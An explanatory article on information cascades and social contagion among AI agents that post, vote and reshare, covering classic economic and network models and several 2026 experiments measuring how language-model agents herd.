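# Information cascades among AI agents that post and reshare online

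## What is an information cascade, and why might AI agents change one?

An information cascade is a series of decisions in which each decision-maker copies earlier choices regardless of its own evidence. Economists developed the idea in the early 1990s to explain why people who choose one after another so often settle on the same option, and why that option is often a bad one. Cascades can form on social media because people who come late to a post see how many others have already upvoted or reshared it. Some of these users are now AI agents, which are programs driven by a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that read, write, vote on and reshare posts on their own. Later agents see those votes and reshares and may treat them as evidence.

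### Two kinds of cascade

Research on social media also uses the word "cascade" to mean a resharing cascade, which is the tree of reshares that grows from one post, whatever the reasons for each reshare. Anyone with a platform's logs can draw this tree. An information cascade is harder to observe because it depends on what the agents would have done if their own evidence had been different, which logs don't record.

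A large resharing tree and an information cascade can each occur without the other. If a thousand agents each check a post against what they know, find it accurate and reshare it, the tree is large. There is no information cascade, though, because any agent that had found an error would not have reshared the post. If a series of agents instead skip a post because earlier agents did, though several would have liked it on their own reading, that is an information cascade, and its tree has no branches. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a journal referee who learns that two other journals have turned a paper down, and so has a reason to reject it before reading it. Studies that start from posts that spread will miss cascades of rejection.

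An agent's private signal is the evidence it has about a post apart from what other agents did. This might be its own reading of the text, or a source that it looked up. Agents herd when they choose what earlier agents chose more often than they would if they decided alone. Herding comes in degrees, and an agent can herd while still giving its private signal some weight. In an information cascade that weight has dropped to zero. (Economists often use "herd" more strictly, for a population in which everyone acts alike from some point on.)

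### Why Carol ignores what she knows

The 1992 model is simple enough to work through by hand. It describes agents adopting or rejecting a behaviour, which here can be resharing a post. At the start, the post is equally likely to be worth sharing or not. Agents decide one at a time in a fixed order. Each gets a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is correct with probability p, where p is more than one half. The signals are independent given the post's true worth. Every agent sees all the earlier decisions but none of the earlier signals. Each aims only to be right and correctly applies Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. An agent that finds the two options equally good tosses a fair coin.

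In their survey of the field, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call the first three agents Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann has only her own signal, so she follows it, and everyone after her can infer it from her choice. Suppose she shares. If Bob's signal is also favourable, he shares too. If it is unfavourable, it exactly cancels Ann's, and he tosses the coin.

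Carol now sees two shares. She knows that Ann's signal was favourable. Bob's probably was too, although he may have had an unfavourable signal and shared because of a coin toss. If Carol's own signal is unfavourable, it cancels Ann's, but Bob's share is still evidence in favour of sharing, so she shares. She would also have shared with a favourable signal, so others can't infer her signal from her decision. The next agent, Dan, therefore faces the same problem as Carol and also shares whatever his signal is, as does everyone after him.

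If Ann and Bob had disagreed, their decisions would have cancelled out and Carol would have been in the same position as Ann. In general, an agent needs to know only the number who shared minus the number who declined. A cascade begins once this difference reaches plus two or minus two. Many forums show a similar number beside every post, upvotes minus downvotes.

When p is 0.7 and the post is worth sharing, Ann and Bob both share with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595, where 0.15 is the chance that Bob has an unfavourable signal but shares because of the coin toss. If the post is not worth sharing, the probability is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195. Seeing both shares raises the probability that the post is worth sharing from 50% to about 75%. Carol's unfavourable signal lowers it to about 57%, which is still above 50%, so she is right to share given what she can see.

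How often does the whole population end up wrong? After each pair of agents one of three things has happened. Say again that the post is good. A correct cascade has started with probability p(p+1)/2, a wrong one with probability (1−p)(2−p)/2, or the pair has cancelled out, with probability p(1−p), and the process begins again. Dividing the chance of a wrong start by the chance of any start gives the long-run probability of a wrong cascade:

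(1−p)(2−p) / (2(1−p+p²))

At p = 0.7 this comes to 0.39/1.58, or about 25%.

| Agents so far | Correct cascade | Wrong cascade | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0.04% |
| No limit | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0% |

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the population, so ten agents do about as well as ten million. An agent that decides alone errs 30% of the time, so watching the others lowers the error rate by five percentage points. Yet the agents together have more than enough information to get the answer right. If 101 agents voted at once, each on its own signal, the majority would be wrong about once in 77,000 tries.

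Whether people share depends on the order in which signals arrive. If two favourable signals come before two unfavourable ones, everybody shares, but nobody does if the order is reversed. If the first person is slightly better informed than the rest, the crowd can be wrong more often. Suppose Ann's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Bob then follows Ann instead of tossing a coin when their signals conflict, so the cascade starts with him, and the crowd is wrong 29% of the time because it relies only on Ann's evidence.

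Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached much the same conclusion. His example has two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, and 100 diners who arrive in turn. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Ninety-nine diners have private signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner's signal cancels hers, leaving the initial 51%, so he goes to A as well. He would have chosen A whatever his signal, so the third diner learns nothing from his choice and also goes there. All 100 eat at A, though their pooled evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

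If the second diner had trusted his own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after him. Banerjee called this harm to others the "herd externality". His formal model is more complex: the options are points on a line, only one gives any return, and some people have no signal at all. In that model, too, the chance that nobody finds the right option does not shrink to zero as the population grows. He observed that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

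### How little it takes to break one

A cascade is fragile because, even after a million agents have joined, it still contains only the evidence of the two who started it. Suppose someone publishes a negative fact-check of the post and every later agent sees it. At p = 0.7, a fact-check that is right only 57% of the time is enough to make the next agent act on its own signal again, though it is much weaker evidence than that agent's private signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved the general result in 1992. After a cascade breaks, agents go back to their own signals for a while, and the next cascade may also be wrong. Repeated public signals make a correct cascade more likely. At p = 0.75, they calculated, the thousandth agent is in a correct cascade 81% of the time with no public signals, 86% with an average of one per thousand agents, and 98% with an average of ten.

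Even the possibility that the right answer has changed can break a cascade. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a case in which, after 100 agents have acted, there is a 5% chance that the right answer has flipped. The next agent can no longer rely on the crowd, so it uses its own signal. The crowd ends up reversing itself more than 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the right answer changes.

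Fragility also helps distinguish information cascades from other kinds of conformity. When people conform because others punish deviants, or because they like to fit in, the conformity becomes harder to break with each person who joins. If a small piece of public evidence fails to shift a crowd, the crowd is probably not in the kind of cascade that the 1992 model describes.

Wrong cascades depend on two further assumptions. One is that actions are coarse. An agent that can only share or not share hides most of what it believes, whereas one that could report "I think 57%" would reveal its signal. With enough gradations, the crowd ends up at or near the truth. Adding only a few options may not help, however. The survey gives an example, again at p = 0.7, in which agents choose a number between 0 and 1 and pay a penalty equal to the square of their error. If they may pick only 0, ½ or 1, Ann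 makes the safe choice of ½ whatever her signal, so nobody learns anything from her and everyone after her picks ½ too. The typical error is then 0.5. With five options it drops below 0.2. When signals are very weak, at p = 0.51, even 49 options do no better than three.

The other assumption is that no private signal is ever overwhelming. Smith and Sørensen (2000) showed in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* that wrong herds can arise if and only if there is a limit on how strong a private signal can be. Without a limit, some agent eventually holds evidence so strong that it acts against the crowd, however large, and later agents learn from its action. An agent with a document that refutes a post outright would be an approximate example. Smith and Sørensen's first draft, circulated in 1996, also distinguished herds from cascades. In a herd without a cascade, everyone ends up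 acting alike, although each agent would still have responded to a strong enough signal. Even when signals have no limit, learning of this kind can be extremely slow. According to the survey, no data could distinguish a world in which overwhelming signals are very rare from one in which they never occur.

### What changes when the agents are programs

An AI agent could in principle take Carol's place without changing the arithmetic. But AI agents may differ from the decision-makers in the model in three ways: how strongly they copy, how correlated their private signals are, and how many of them act at once.

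Carol copies exactly as much as the evidence warrants. Another agent might see ten shares in a row and treat each as a separate piece of evidence, forgetting that most of the ten were copying. At p = 0.7, it will be 99.98% sure that the post is good, when it should be 75% sure. Such an agent is poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Rational agents in a cascade are well calibrated. The economists Eyster and Rabin give the example of choosing a restaurant. If there is a 40% chance that rational diners settle on the wrong one, their average confidence cannot exceed 60%. Good calibration doesn't prevent wrong cascades, but it keeps them fragile, because agents that are only 75% sure will listen to a fact-check that an agent that is 99.98% sure will ignore.

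Copying too little can help later agents. In the survey's example, a slightly overconfident Bob follows his own signal where a rational Bob would toss a coin. He does no worse on average, and everyone from Carol onwards decides better because they can infer his signal from his choice. If every agent broke ties this way, the rate of wrong cascades at p = 0.7 would fall from 25% to about 16%. The best behavior for the group therefore differs slightly from the best behavior for each agent. Experiments would have to show where real AI agents fall between these extremes.

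Correlated signals are arguably the deeper problem. The model assumes that Ann, Bob and Carol make their mistakes independently, but two agents that run on the same language model and read the same post may misjudge it in the same way, for the same reason. Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all the agents share a single signal that is right 70% of the time, so they always agree, and 30% of the time they are all wrong. From outside, this looks just like an information cascade, but it isn't one, because no agent has disregarded its own evidence. Voting no longer helps, because the 101 agents that almost never erred as a group now err as often as one agent alone. In a milder case, where the agents share one signal on half of all posts and judge independently on the rest, the majority is wrong 15% of the time, and adding more agents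 doesn't lower that rate.

Agreement among people who judged a post separately is strong evidence that the post is good. Agreement among AI agents might also come from copying or a shared bias. The remedy depends on the cause, since hiding the vote count would address copying but not a shared bias.

In the model, each agent waits for the one before. Programs can read a new post within seconds of its appearance, so many may vote before any has seen the others' votes. This helps if their signals are independent. When eleven agents decide blind at p = 0.7, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly suggested in 1992 that it may be better to keep the first batch of decisions hidden until the whole batch is in. With correlated signals the advantage disappears, and the post gets a large and possibly wrong score before anyone else arrives. Speed and numbers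 also make manipulation easier. Two early shares are enough to start a cascade in the model, and an operator who runs a few hundred accounts can easily supply them, as long as later agents take the accounts for independent readers.

### Where such agents are in late 2026

Some AI agents already have their own social network, Moltbook, where they do the posting and voting. Others pose as people online, as in influence campaigns that try to make a claim look popular.

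Personal assistants that act for their owners may soon matter more than either. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched one for adults, called Muse, on September 8, 2026 (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). On October 21, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on a call that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up. He said Meta expects Muse to serve billions of people, and that "billions of Muses in a network at scale" could do more for people and businesses by working together. He wanted to build that network "as quickly as possible". Yildirim (2026), in *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*, noted that it was unclear what the collaboration would involve; it might not include posting or voting.

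Cascades can also form without posts. A shopping agent that consults ratings or bestseller lists is looking at earlier choices, just as Carol did. Shopping is the most common use of Muse, and more than a quarter of its users shop with it, Zuckerberg said. He also listed Meta's own frontier model, Muse Wonder, among the quarter's launches, according to Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. If most of the agents in the planned network ran on Muse Wonder, the network would contain far fewer independent judgements than agents, and the assumption of independent signals would be the hardest part of the 1992 model to defend.

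## When does a post spread through a network of AI agents?

In the 1992 model, every agent sees all the earlier decisions. On a social network, an agent mostly sees what the accounts it follows have shared, so how far a post spreads also depends on who follows whom. Models of this process differ mainly in what makes an agent share a post: a reshare by any one contact, by a large enough fraction of its contacts, or by at least two contacts. These models of resharing cascades leave out whether the post is true.

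### Reproduction numbers

The simplest model, a branching process, is also the starting point for models of epidemics. Each reshare causes R new reshares on average, where R is the reproduction number. One share leads to R reshares, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average size of the whole cascade, counting the first share, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If each share causes R further shares on average, a post gets an average total, counting the first share, of 2 shares at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. A small rise in agents' readiness to share therefore adds few shares to most posts but many to posts whose R is already close to 1. When R is above 1, a post can keep spreading until it runs out of agents, though it may still die out early by chance. If the number of further shares each share causes follows a Poisson distribution (a standard choice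 for counts of independent events), a post with R = 1.5 dies out early about 42% of the time.

R is the number of new agents that a reshare reaches, multiplied by the chance that each of them reshares. R is higher when contacts are spread unevenly among agents. Suppose every agent has seven contacts and each contact has a 12% chance of resharing. An agent that got the post from one contact can pass it to the other six, so R is 0.72. Now suppose half the agents have two contacts and half have twelve. The average is still seven, but most links lead to the well-connected half, and an agent at the end of a random link has on average about 9.6 other contacts. R is now 1.15, so the same post can spread widely.

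### Thresholds, and a window for cascades

A branching model treats each contact's reshare as a separate chance to pass the post on. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), each person instead has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in which one person riots unprompted, another joins once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot, although the two crowds are almost identical.

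Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in what individuals do makes such outcomes more predictable, because they depend less on the exact mix of thresholds. Someone who needs two rioters but occasionally joins after one could keep the riot spreading in Granovetter's second crowd. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so AI agents probably act somewhat randomly too.

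Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, put thresholds on a network. An agent's adoption threshold in his model is the fraction of its contacts that must have shared before it shares. Say that this is 18% for everyone. An agent with five contacts shares as soon as one of them has, because one in five is 20%. An agent with six contacts needs two. A post that starts from a single agent can get going only through agents for which one sharing contact is enough, and Watts called these vulnerable. His condition for a global cascade, meaning one that takes in a sizeable fraction of even a very large network, is

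Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z

where pₖ is the fraction of agents with k contacts, ρₖ is the fraction of those that are vulnerable, and z is the average number of contacts. Dividing both sides by z gives the condition R > 1, with R counting only the reshares that a single sharing contact can cause. The k − 1 appears because one of the agent's contacts has already shared. With a threshold of 18% and links placed at random, the formula gives these values:

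| Average number of contacts | R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.34 |

Global cascades are possible only in the middle of this range. Agents with very few contacts are easy to trigger but have almost nobody to pass the post to, and one share barely affects agents with many contacts. Watts simulated networks of 10,000 agents, switching on one agent at a time, and found global cascades in nearly the same part of the range.

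Near the lower edge of the window, cascades come in all sizes, but near the upper edge, almost every post stops spreading immediately and a rare one reaches the whole network. In one set of 1,000 trials near the upper edge, on networks of 1,000 agents, Watts saw a single large cascade, which filled the network. The post that started it was no different from the 999 that failed. A long record of small cascades on a densely connected platform is therefore weak evidence that a large one cannot happen.

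In this model, cascades are easier when thresholds vary more and harder when the number of contacts varies more. Variation in contacts makes them harder because the agents that one share can trigger have few contacts to pass it on to. It has the opposite effect in the branching example. That argument may fail on platforms where following is one-way. *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* gives the threshold rule for such networks, in which only the accounts that an agent follows count towards its threshold. An account that follows three others and has ten thousand followers would therefore be easy to trigger and able to reach many.

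Where a post starts also matters. Near the edges of the window, an account with 100 contacts is roughly 20 times as likely to start a cascade as one with five. The number of initial sharers matters even more. Watts's condition assumes very few initial sharers, and *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that with enough of them, a large cascade will occur whatever the threshold.

### Posts that need several sources

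Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argued that many behaviours, which they called complex contagions, never spread to a person from just one source. A strange story is more believable when different people tell it, and joining a protest is safer when several friends have joined. The spread of a complex contagion depends on the number of separate sources rather than the number of exposures, so ten reminders from one account count only once. By contrast, if each exposure to a disease carries a 5% risk of infection, ten exposures carry a 40% risk, even if all ten come from the same person.

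If agents share a post only after several of their contacts have, that changes which networks help it spread. Suppose agents form a ring, each linked to the two nearest on either side, and each shares a post once two of its contacts have. Two neighbours that share will trigger the next agent along, which helps to trigger the one after, and the post travels round the ring. Moving one link to join two distant parts of the ring would create a short cut for a disease, which can spread through a single contact. It wouldn't help the post, because the agent at the far end would still have only one contact that had shared it. A short cut for the post takes three links, two to trigger the first agent there and a third to help that agent trigger its neighbour. If agents needed five sources, it would take 15. Links moved at random almost never line up in this way, and each link taken from the ring weakens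 the route that the post was already using.

Centola and Macy also simulated grids of 40,000 agents with eight neighbours each. When agents needed to see a post from only two or three sources before passing it on, moving some links at random sped up the spread, but moving more than a critical fraction stopped it almost completely. Long links and hubs therefore help posts that need only one source, while groups whose members share many contacts help posts that need reinforcement.

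Their main analysis used strict thresholds. In reply, *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) shows that long links also speed up complex contagions when agents sometimes adopt below their threshold. In that case, adding long links is a better way to increase spread than linking friends of friends.

Whether a post spreads therefore depends heavily on the chance that an agent shares it when exactly one of its contacts has. *Temporal profiles of avalanches on networks* explains that this chance falls as the number of contacts grows under Watts's rule, but stays the same if agents count sharers. The chance is hard to measure in people, but a researcher can estimate it for a language model by asking the same question hundreds of times.

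### Two of ten and twenty of a hundred

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked mistral:7b, a small model that anyone can download, whether it would reshare posts. They told the model that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement, gave it the text of a post, said how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked for a YES or NO. The four posts were "Migration must be limited.", "Migration must be stopped.", "The police should be defunded." and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun."

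Each version of the prompt was sent 200 times. The fraction of YES answers gives f(m,k), the chance that an agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have. The tests covered 147 values of k between 1 and 155, and every possible m for each, which took about two million queries per post.

Agents with more contacts needed a smaller fraction of them. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared, the chance of sharing was at most 1%. When 20 of 100 had, it was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Sharing became more likely than not at about 6 or 7 sharers among 20 contacts, 9 to 15 among 50, and 12 to 18 among 152. So the model followed neither a fixed fraction, as in Watts's rule, nor a fixed count. (People may differ here: Baumann and Starnini cite work on Skype users whose threshold fractions did not seem to depend on how many contacts they had.)

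The wording of the post mattered most when few of an agent's contacts had shared it. With one sharer among three contacts, the chance that the agent would share was 82% for the gun post, 23% for the police post, 20% for "limited" and 2% for "stopped". For agents with few contacts, the gun post was close to a simple contagion, while "stopped" needed several sharers. When all of an agent's contacts had shared a post, the agent almost always did too, whichever post it was. Its own reading of the post then had almost no effect on its choice, which is characteristic of an information cascade. The posts are opinions with no right answer, though, so the experiment can't show whether the crowd was wrong.

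Baumann and Starnini then placed 1,000 such agents on three kinds of network. Two had random links, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. The third had hubs. Most of its agents had three to five contacts, but the best-connected agent in any network of this kind had 155. Each cascade started with a randomly chosen fraction of the agents, the seed fraction, sharing the post. In each round, an agent decided again only if more of its contacts had shared since its last decision, and no agent could take back a share. Baumann and Starnini ran 100 cascades at each of 12 seed fractions (nine for the gun post on the network with hubs).

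In this study, the tipping seed is the seed fraction at which the cascade reaches at least half the agents. It ranged from 5.6% to 14.7% on the network with hubs, depending on the post, and from 5.9% to 20.6% on the random network with five contacts. Hubs generally made global cascades easier, whereas in Watts's model they make them harder. A likely reason is that the hubs in this study joined a cascade after a smaller fraction of their contacts had joined than other agents needed, while in Watts's model that fraction is the same for everyone.

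On the sparsest network, the cascades of three posts grew smoothly as the seed grew. The gun post's cascade jumped in size, and a seed of about 1.6% was enough for it to reach 73% of agents. For a vanishingly small seed, R was 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts and 0.79 for the gun post, which is still below 1, so a lone share would soon die out. But with 16 seeds among 1,000 agents, some agents see two or more sharers, and the calculation of R leaves this out.

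### From one agent to a thousand

To predict these results without running the whole simulation, Baumann and Starnini used mean-field theory, which replaces each agent's particular contacts with an average contact. Let s be the seed fraction and q the chance that the agent at the end of a random link shares. Then

q = s + (1 − s) Σ wₖ A(k,q)

An agent shares a post either because it is a seed or because its contacts have led it to. In the equation for q, wₖ is the fraction of links that lead to an agent with k contacts, and A(k,q) is the chance that such an agent shares when each of its other k − 1 contacts shares with chance q. Since q is on both sides, the equation can be solved by starting at q = 0, calculating the right-hand side, using the result as the new q, and repeating until q stops changing.

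The measurements affect the result through A. Each new contact that shares a post gives an agent another chance to share it. If the agent has a 20% chance of sharing after the first contact does and a 50% chance after the second, the probability that it has shared the post by then is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%.

A simpler case shows where tipping points come from. Suppose that every agent in a large random network has four contacts and shares once two of them have. With a seed fraction of 10%, q climbs from 0.100 to 0.125, 0.139 and 0.147 and settles at 0.167, and about 22% of the agents end up sharing. With 12%, q rises to 1 and everyone shares. The tipping point is a seed fraction of one ninth, or about 11.1%. R for a single share is zero in this network because one sharing contact is never enough, so someone who measured only R would wrongly conclude that the post couldn't spread.

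With the measured f(m,k), the theory gave these tipping seeds:

| Post | Chance of sharing if 1 of 3 contacts has | Random network, 2 contacts | Random network, 5 contacts | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to own a gun | 82% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Police defunded | 23% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Migration limited | 20% | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration stopped | 2% | above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

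These are close to the simulated values on the random network with five contacts and slightly low on the network with hubs, where a population of only 1,000 makes the jump less sharp. The agreement is not very surprising because, as Baumann and Starnini point out, each simulated agent sees only the post, m and k, so f(m,k) describes it completely. More surprisingly, the police post, and to a lesser extent "limited", spread slightly earlier in the simulations than their measured responses implied. Small errors in f could be responsible, since they matter most near a tipping point.

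### What goes wrong with an average agent

Measuring how agents respond at every m and k takes many trials. A simpler method is to measure how they respond to a given fraction of sharers, ignoring how many contacts they have. Baumann and Starnini tested this by averaging their curves over all the values of k in each network. For three posts, the averaged response overpredicted the spread on every network. On the network with hubs, it put the tipping seed at 1% or less, while the full response put it at 4% to 13%. Agents with ten or more contacts were 11% of that population but had 94% of the weight in the average, so the averaged response was close to that of a hub.

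Weighting each k by how many agents have it reduced the error but did not remove it, and the error was not always in the same direction. On the sparsest network, the average gave the gun post a 45% chance of passing to an agent with one sharer among three contacts. The true figure was 82%, so the average failed to predict the global cascade.

A response curve measured in one large group did even worse. Baumann and Starnini applied the curve for agents with 155 contacts to every agent. Every post took over every network, even from the smallest seed they tried (0.5%), when they read the curve in terms of the fraction of contacts, but hardly any post spread when they read it in terms of the number. This matters because earlier studies had measured AI agents in groups like this, where everyone sees everyone.

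Could a correction factor rescue the cheap measurement? Baumann and Starnini derived the error for small differences between the true and averaged responses:

error in final size ≈ Σ W(m,k) × δF(m,k)

Here δF(m,k) is the difference between the two responses for an agent with m sharers among k contacts, after allowing for repeated chances to share. The weight W(m,k) is large for the combinations of m and k that occur during the cascade. It is larger for hubs, because more links lead to them. Part of it contains the factor 1/(1 − G′) from the branching formula, where G′ is the average number of further links that one extra sharing link activates. As G′ approaches 1, the tipping point, even a tiny error about individual agents can cause a large one about the whole group.

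The error is zero if every agent has the same number of contacts, and it generally grows as contacts become more unequal. But two posts whose responses depend on k to the same degree can have errors that differ on the same network, typically by a factor of about two, because the responses differ in different places. No single factor calculated from the network can therefore correct the error for every post. The formula came within about 20% of the simulated error in most of the cases where the two predicted cascades stayed close, but it failed on the network with hubs, where the predictions moved apart.

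How far these findings apply to deployed agents is uncertain. The experiment used one model, much weaker than those now in wide use, with one prompt and four short political slogans. The instruction to maximise engagement may have made the agents more willing to share whatever was popular, and the prompt equated sharing with support. The agents had no memory, didn't know who had shared the post and never saw what anyone had said about it. Unlike in most human networks, an agent's contacts were rarely connected to each other, so the experiment did not test Centola and Macy's claim about clustering.

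### Clusters, and beliefs that stick

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, tested how peer endorsements affect whether an agent accepts a belief, rather than whether it reshares a post. They told a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that some number of its ten peers had accepted a forecast such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston", and asked whether it accepted the forecast too. The chance of acceptance rose with the number of endorsements, following an S-shaped curve. The model became more likely than not to accept a plausible forecast after endorsements from 3 expert peers or about 9 unreliable ones. The persona in the prompt could override these effects. A credulous agent accepted implausible forecasts after one endorsement, while a sceptical one never accepted any.

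They then put 30 agents on networks that had the same average number of contacts but differed in clustering. With Qwen, beliefs reached 67% of agents on average in the clustered networks and 43% in nearly random ones. The figures were 83% and 65% with Mistral-7B, and 62% and 48% with Qwen for claims about commuting times. Centola and Macy would predict this wider spread in clustered networks.

Banerjee and Moghaddas made the comparison in the narrow range of plausibility where a belief could either catch on or fail, because that is where the network can make the most difference. They also cite Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2025), who found that clustering helps only if people almost never adopt a belief without reinforcement and almost always adopt it with reinforcement. Banerjee and Moghaddas's agents fit that description, but Baumann and Starnini's gun post does not, and clustering might well slow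 its spread.

The simulation's prompt told each agent what fraction of its contacts believed the claim, expressed as a number out of ten regardless of how many contacts the agent had. This design made the agents follow a fraction rule, although Baumann and Starnini found that mistral:7b does not follow one when it knows its true number of contacts. The clustering result therefore applies most directly to a platform that displays a standardised score.

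In a second experiment, agents could also drop a belief. Banerjee and Moghaddas gradually raised the fraction of agents that could never abandon the claim until the whole population accepted it, then lowered that fraction back to zero, and every agent still accepted the claim. The gap between the support needed to establish a belief and the support needed to keep it was widest for the least plausible claims. This consensus seems more stable than the fragile cascades in the 1992 model, but the experimenters only withdrew the committed believers and gave the agents no evidence against the claim. They did not test whether a fact-check would have broken the consensus.

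### When a better model of the agent forecasts the group worse

Agents that exchange messages and have personas are harder to reduce to a formula than Baumann and Starnini's, which saw two numbers and a slogan. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) examines 9,455 recorded discussions in which 32 agents revised a yes-or-no opinion over eight rounds. The agents ran on one of four language models and had positive or negative relationships with their neighbours. Itkin fitted simple statistical models to the agents' decisions and scored each model in two ways. The first score measured how well it predicted an agent's next opinion from the real discussion so far. For the second, the statistical model started from the initial opinions and generated every later one itself, and Itkin compared the group's average opinion with the real one.

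The individual and group scores often led to different conclusions. Adding the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved predictions of individuals in all 16 combinations of language model, question type and test. It also improved group forecasts on average for new questions, but when both the questions and the network were new, the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Adding opinions from earlier rounds improved individual predictions in 15 of the 16 combinations but made no clear difference to group forecasts.

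In one case, which Itkin chose because the reversal was so clear, adding neighbours' opinions to a model cut its error in predicting individuals from 0.183 to 0.145 but raised its error in predicting the group from 0.421 to 0.531. Opinions were measured on a scale from −1 to 1. A third model, which ignored the other agents entirely, had the largest individual error of the three, at 0.224, but by far the smallest group error, at 0.171.

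This can happen because a model that generates its own history carries its errors into later rounds. If it slightly overstates agreement in round one, every agent in round two sees a more agreeable crowd than the real one. The group error is provably small if predictions of individuals are accurate enough, but the bound on that error loosens with every added agent and round. With 1,000 agents and ten rounds, an average error of 0.001 per decision (in the units of Itkin's individual scores) already makes the bound too loose to rule out anything. The bound also has a term for how far agents' choices in the same round move together, which predictions of one agent at a time cannot capture.

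Itkin fixed his methods in advance for a final test on 24 new statements. For agents running on Qwen, he gave the statistical models data from three rounds and used them to forecast the next three. A model with just two numbers, the chance that an agent will agree in the next round if it agrees now and the chance if it disagrees now, had a squared error of 0.014. A model that used the network and was fitted to the same three rounds had an error of 0.144. A platform may therefore learn more from a post's first few rounds than from a detailed model of its agents. However, Itkin's agents were changing opinions, not resharing, and a post just short of its tipping point can look much like one that will not spread.

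## Do AI agents follow the crowd more than people do?

In laboratory experiments, people usually copy one another less than would be best for them. Economists have tested the 1992 model on volunteers since Anderson and Holt's experiment of 1997, and *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) summarises the results. Weizsäcker pooled many of these experiments in 2010 and found that people followed their own signals too often. People can also misread a crowd. In a version where four people chose at a time, they would have done much better by ignoring all earlier choices. Because people usually copy too little, an AI agent that copies more than a person does may be making better decisions for itself, even though later agents learn less from its choices.

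### The Music Lab experiment

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment called Music Lab. Their website offered 48 songs by unknown bands, which visitors could listen to and download. It placed each visitor in one of nine separate "worlds". In the independent world, nobody saw what others had done. In the other eight, the influence worlds, visitors saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Different influence worlds had different hits, even though all the counts started at zero, so popularity did not depend only on a song's appeal. The gap between hits and flops was also wider than in the independent world. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads.

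Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) recreated the Music Lab experiment with language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They generated 48 new songs with AI to reduce the risk that a model already knew from its training which ones were popular. The agents got titles and lyrics but no audio. Each had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres. Each agent picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. Every recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

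Each of 13 models had an independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each. In the influence worlds, agents saw counts beside the titles, which were in random order in eight worlds and ordered by count in the other eight. The experiment used 168,480 agents in all.

To measure herding, Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of the recommendations in an influence world, pᵢ, with its share in the same model's independent world, qᵢ. Their main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

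D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence, D, is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. Suppose there are only two songs, and independent agents like them equally. D is 0.020 if an influence world splits 60–40 and 0.193 if it splits 80–20. The winning song's share is three times as far above 50% in the second case, but D is nearly ten times as large.

The other main measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share of recommendations between two influence worlds, across all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. A song that got 30% of the recommendations in one world and 2% in another would contribute a difference of 28 percentage points for that pair. Unlike divergence, which measures how far the crowd moved from independent choices, unpredictability measures how much the crowd's choices would vary if the experiment were repeated.

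### Nine times the human figure

When agents saw the counts in random order, their average divergence was about nine times that of the people in the original Music Lab, and when the songs were also ranked, it was about four times as large. As the two-song example shows, market shares that move only about three times as far can produce a ninefold divergence.

The gap in unpredictability was smaller. Hashemi and colleagues divided the models into reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and non-reasoning models, which answer directly. The non-reasoning models were on average more than twice as unpredictable as people in both conditions, but the reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people. With ranked songs, three reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people.

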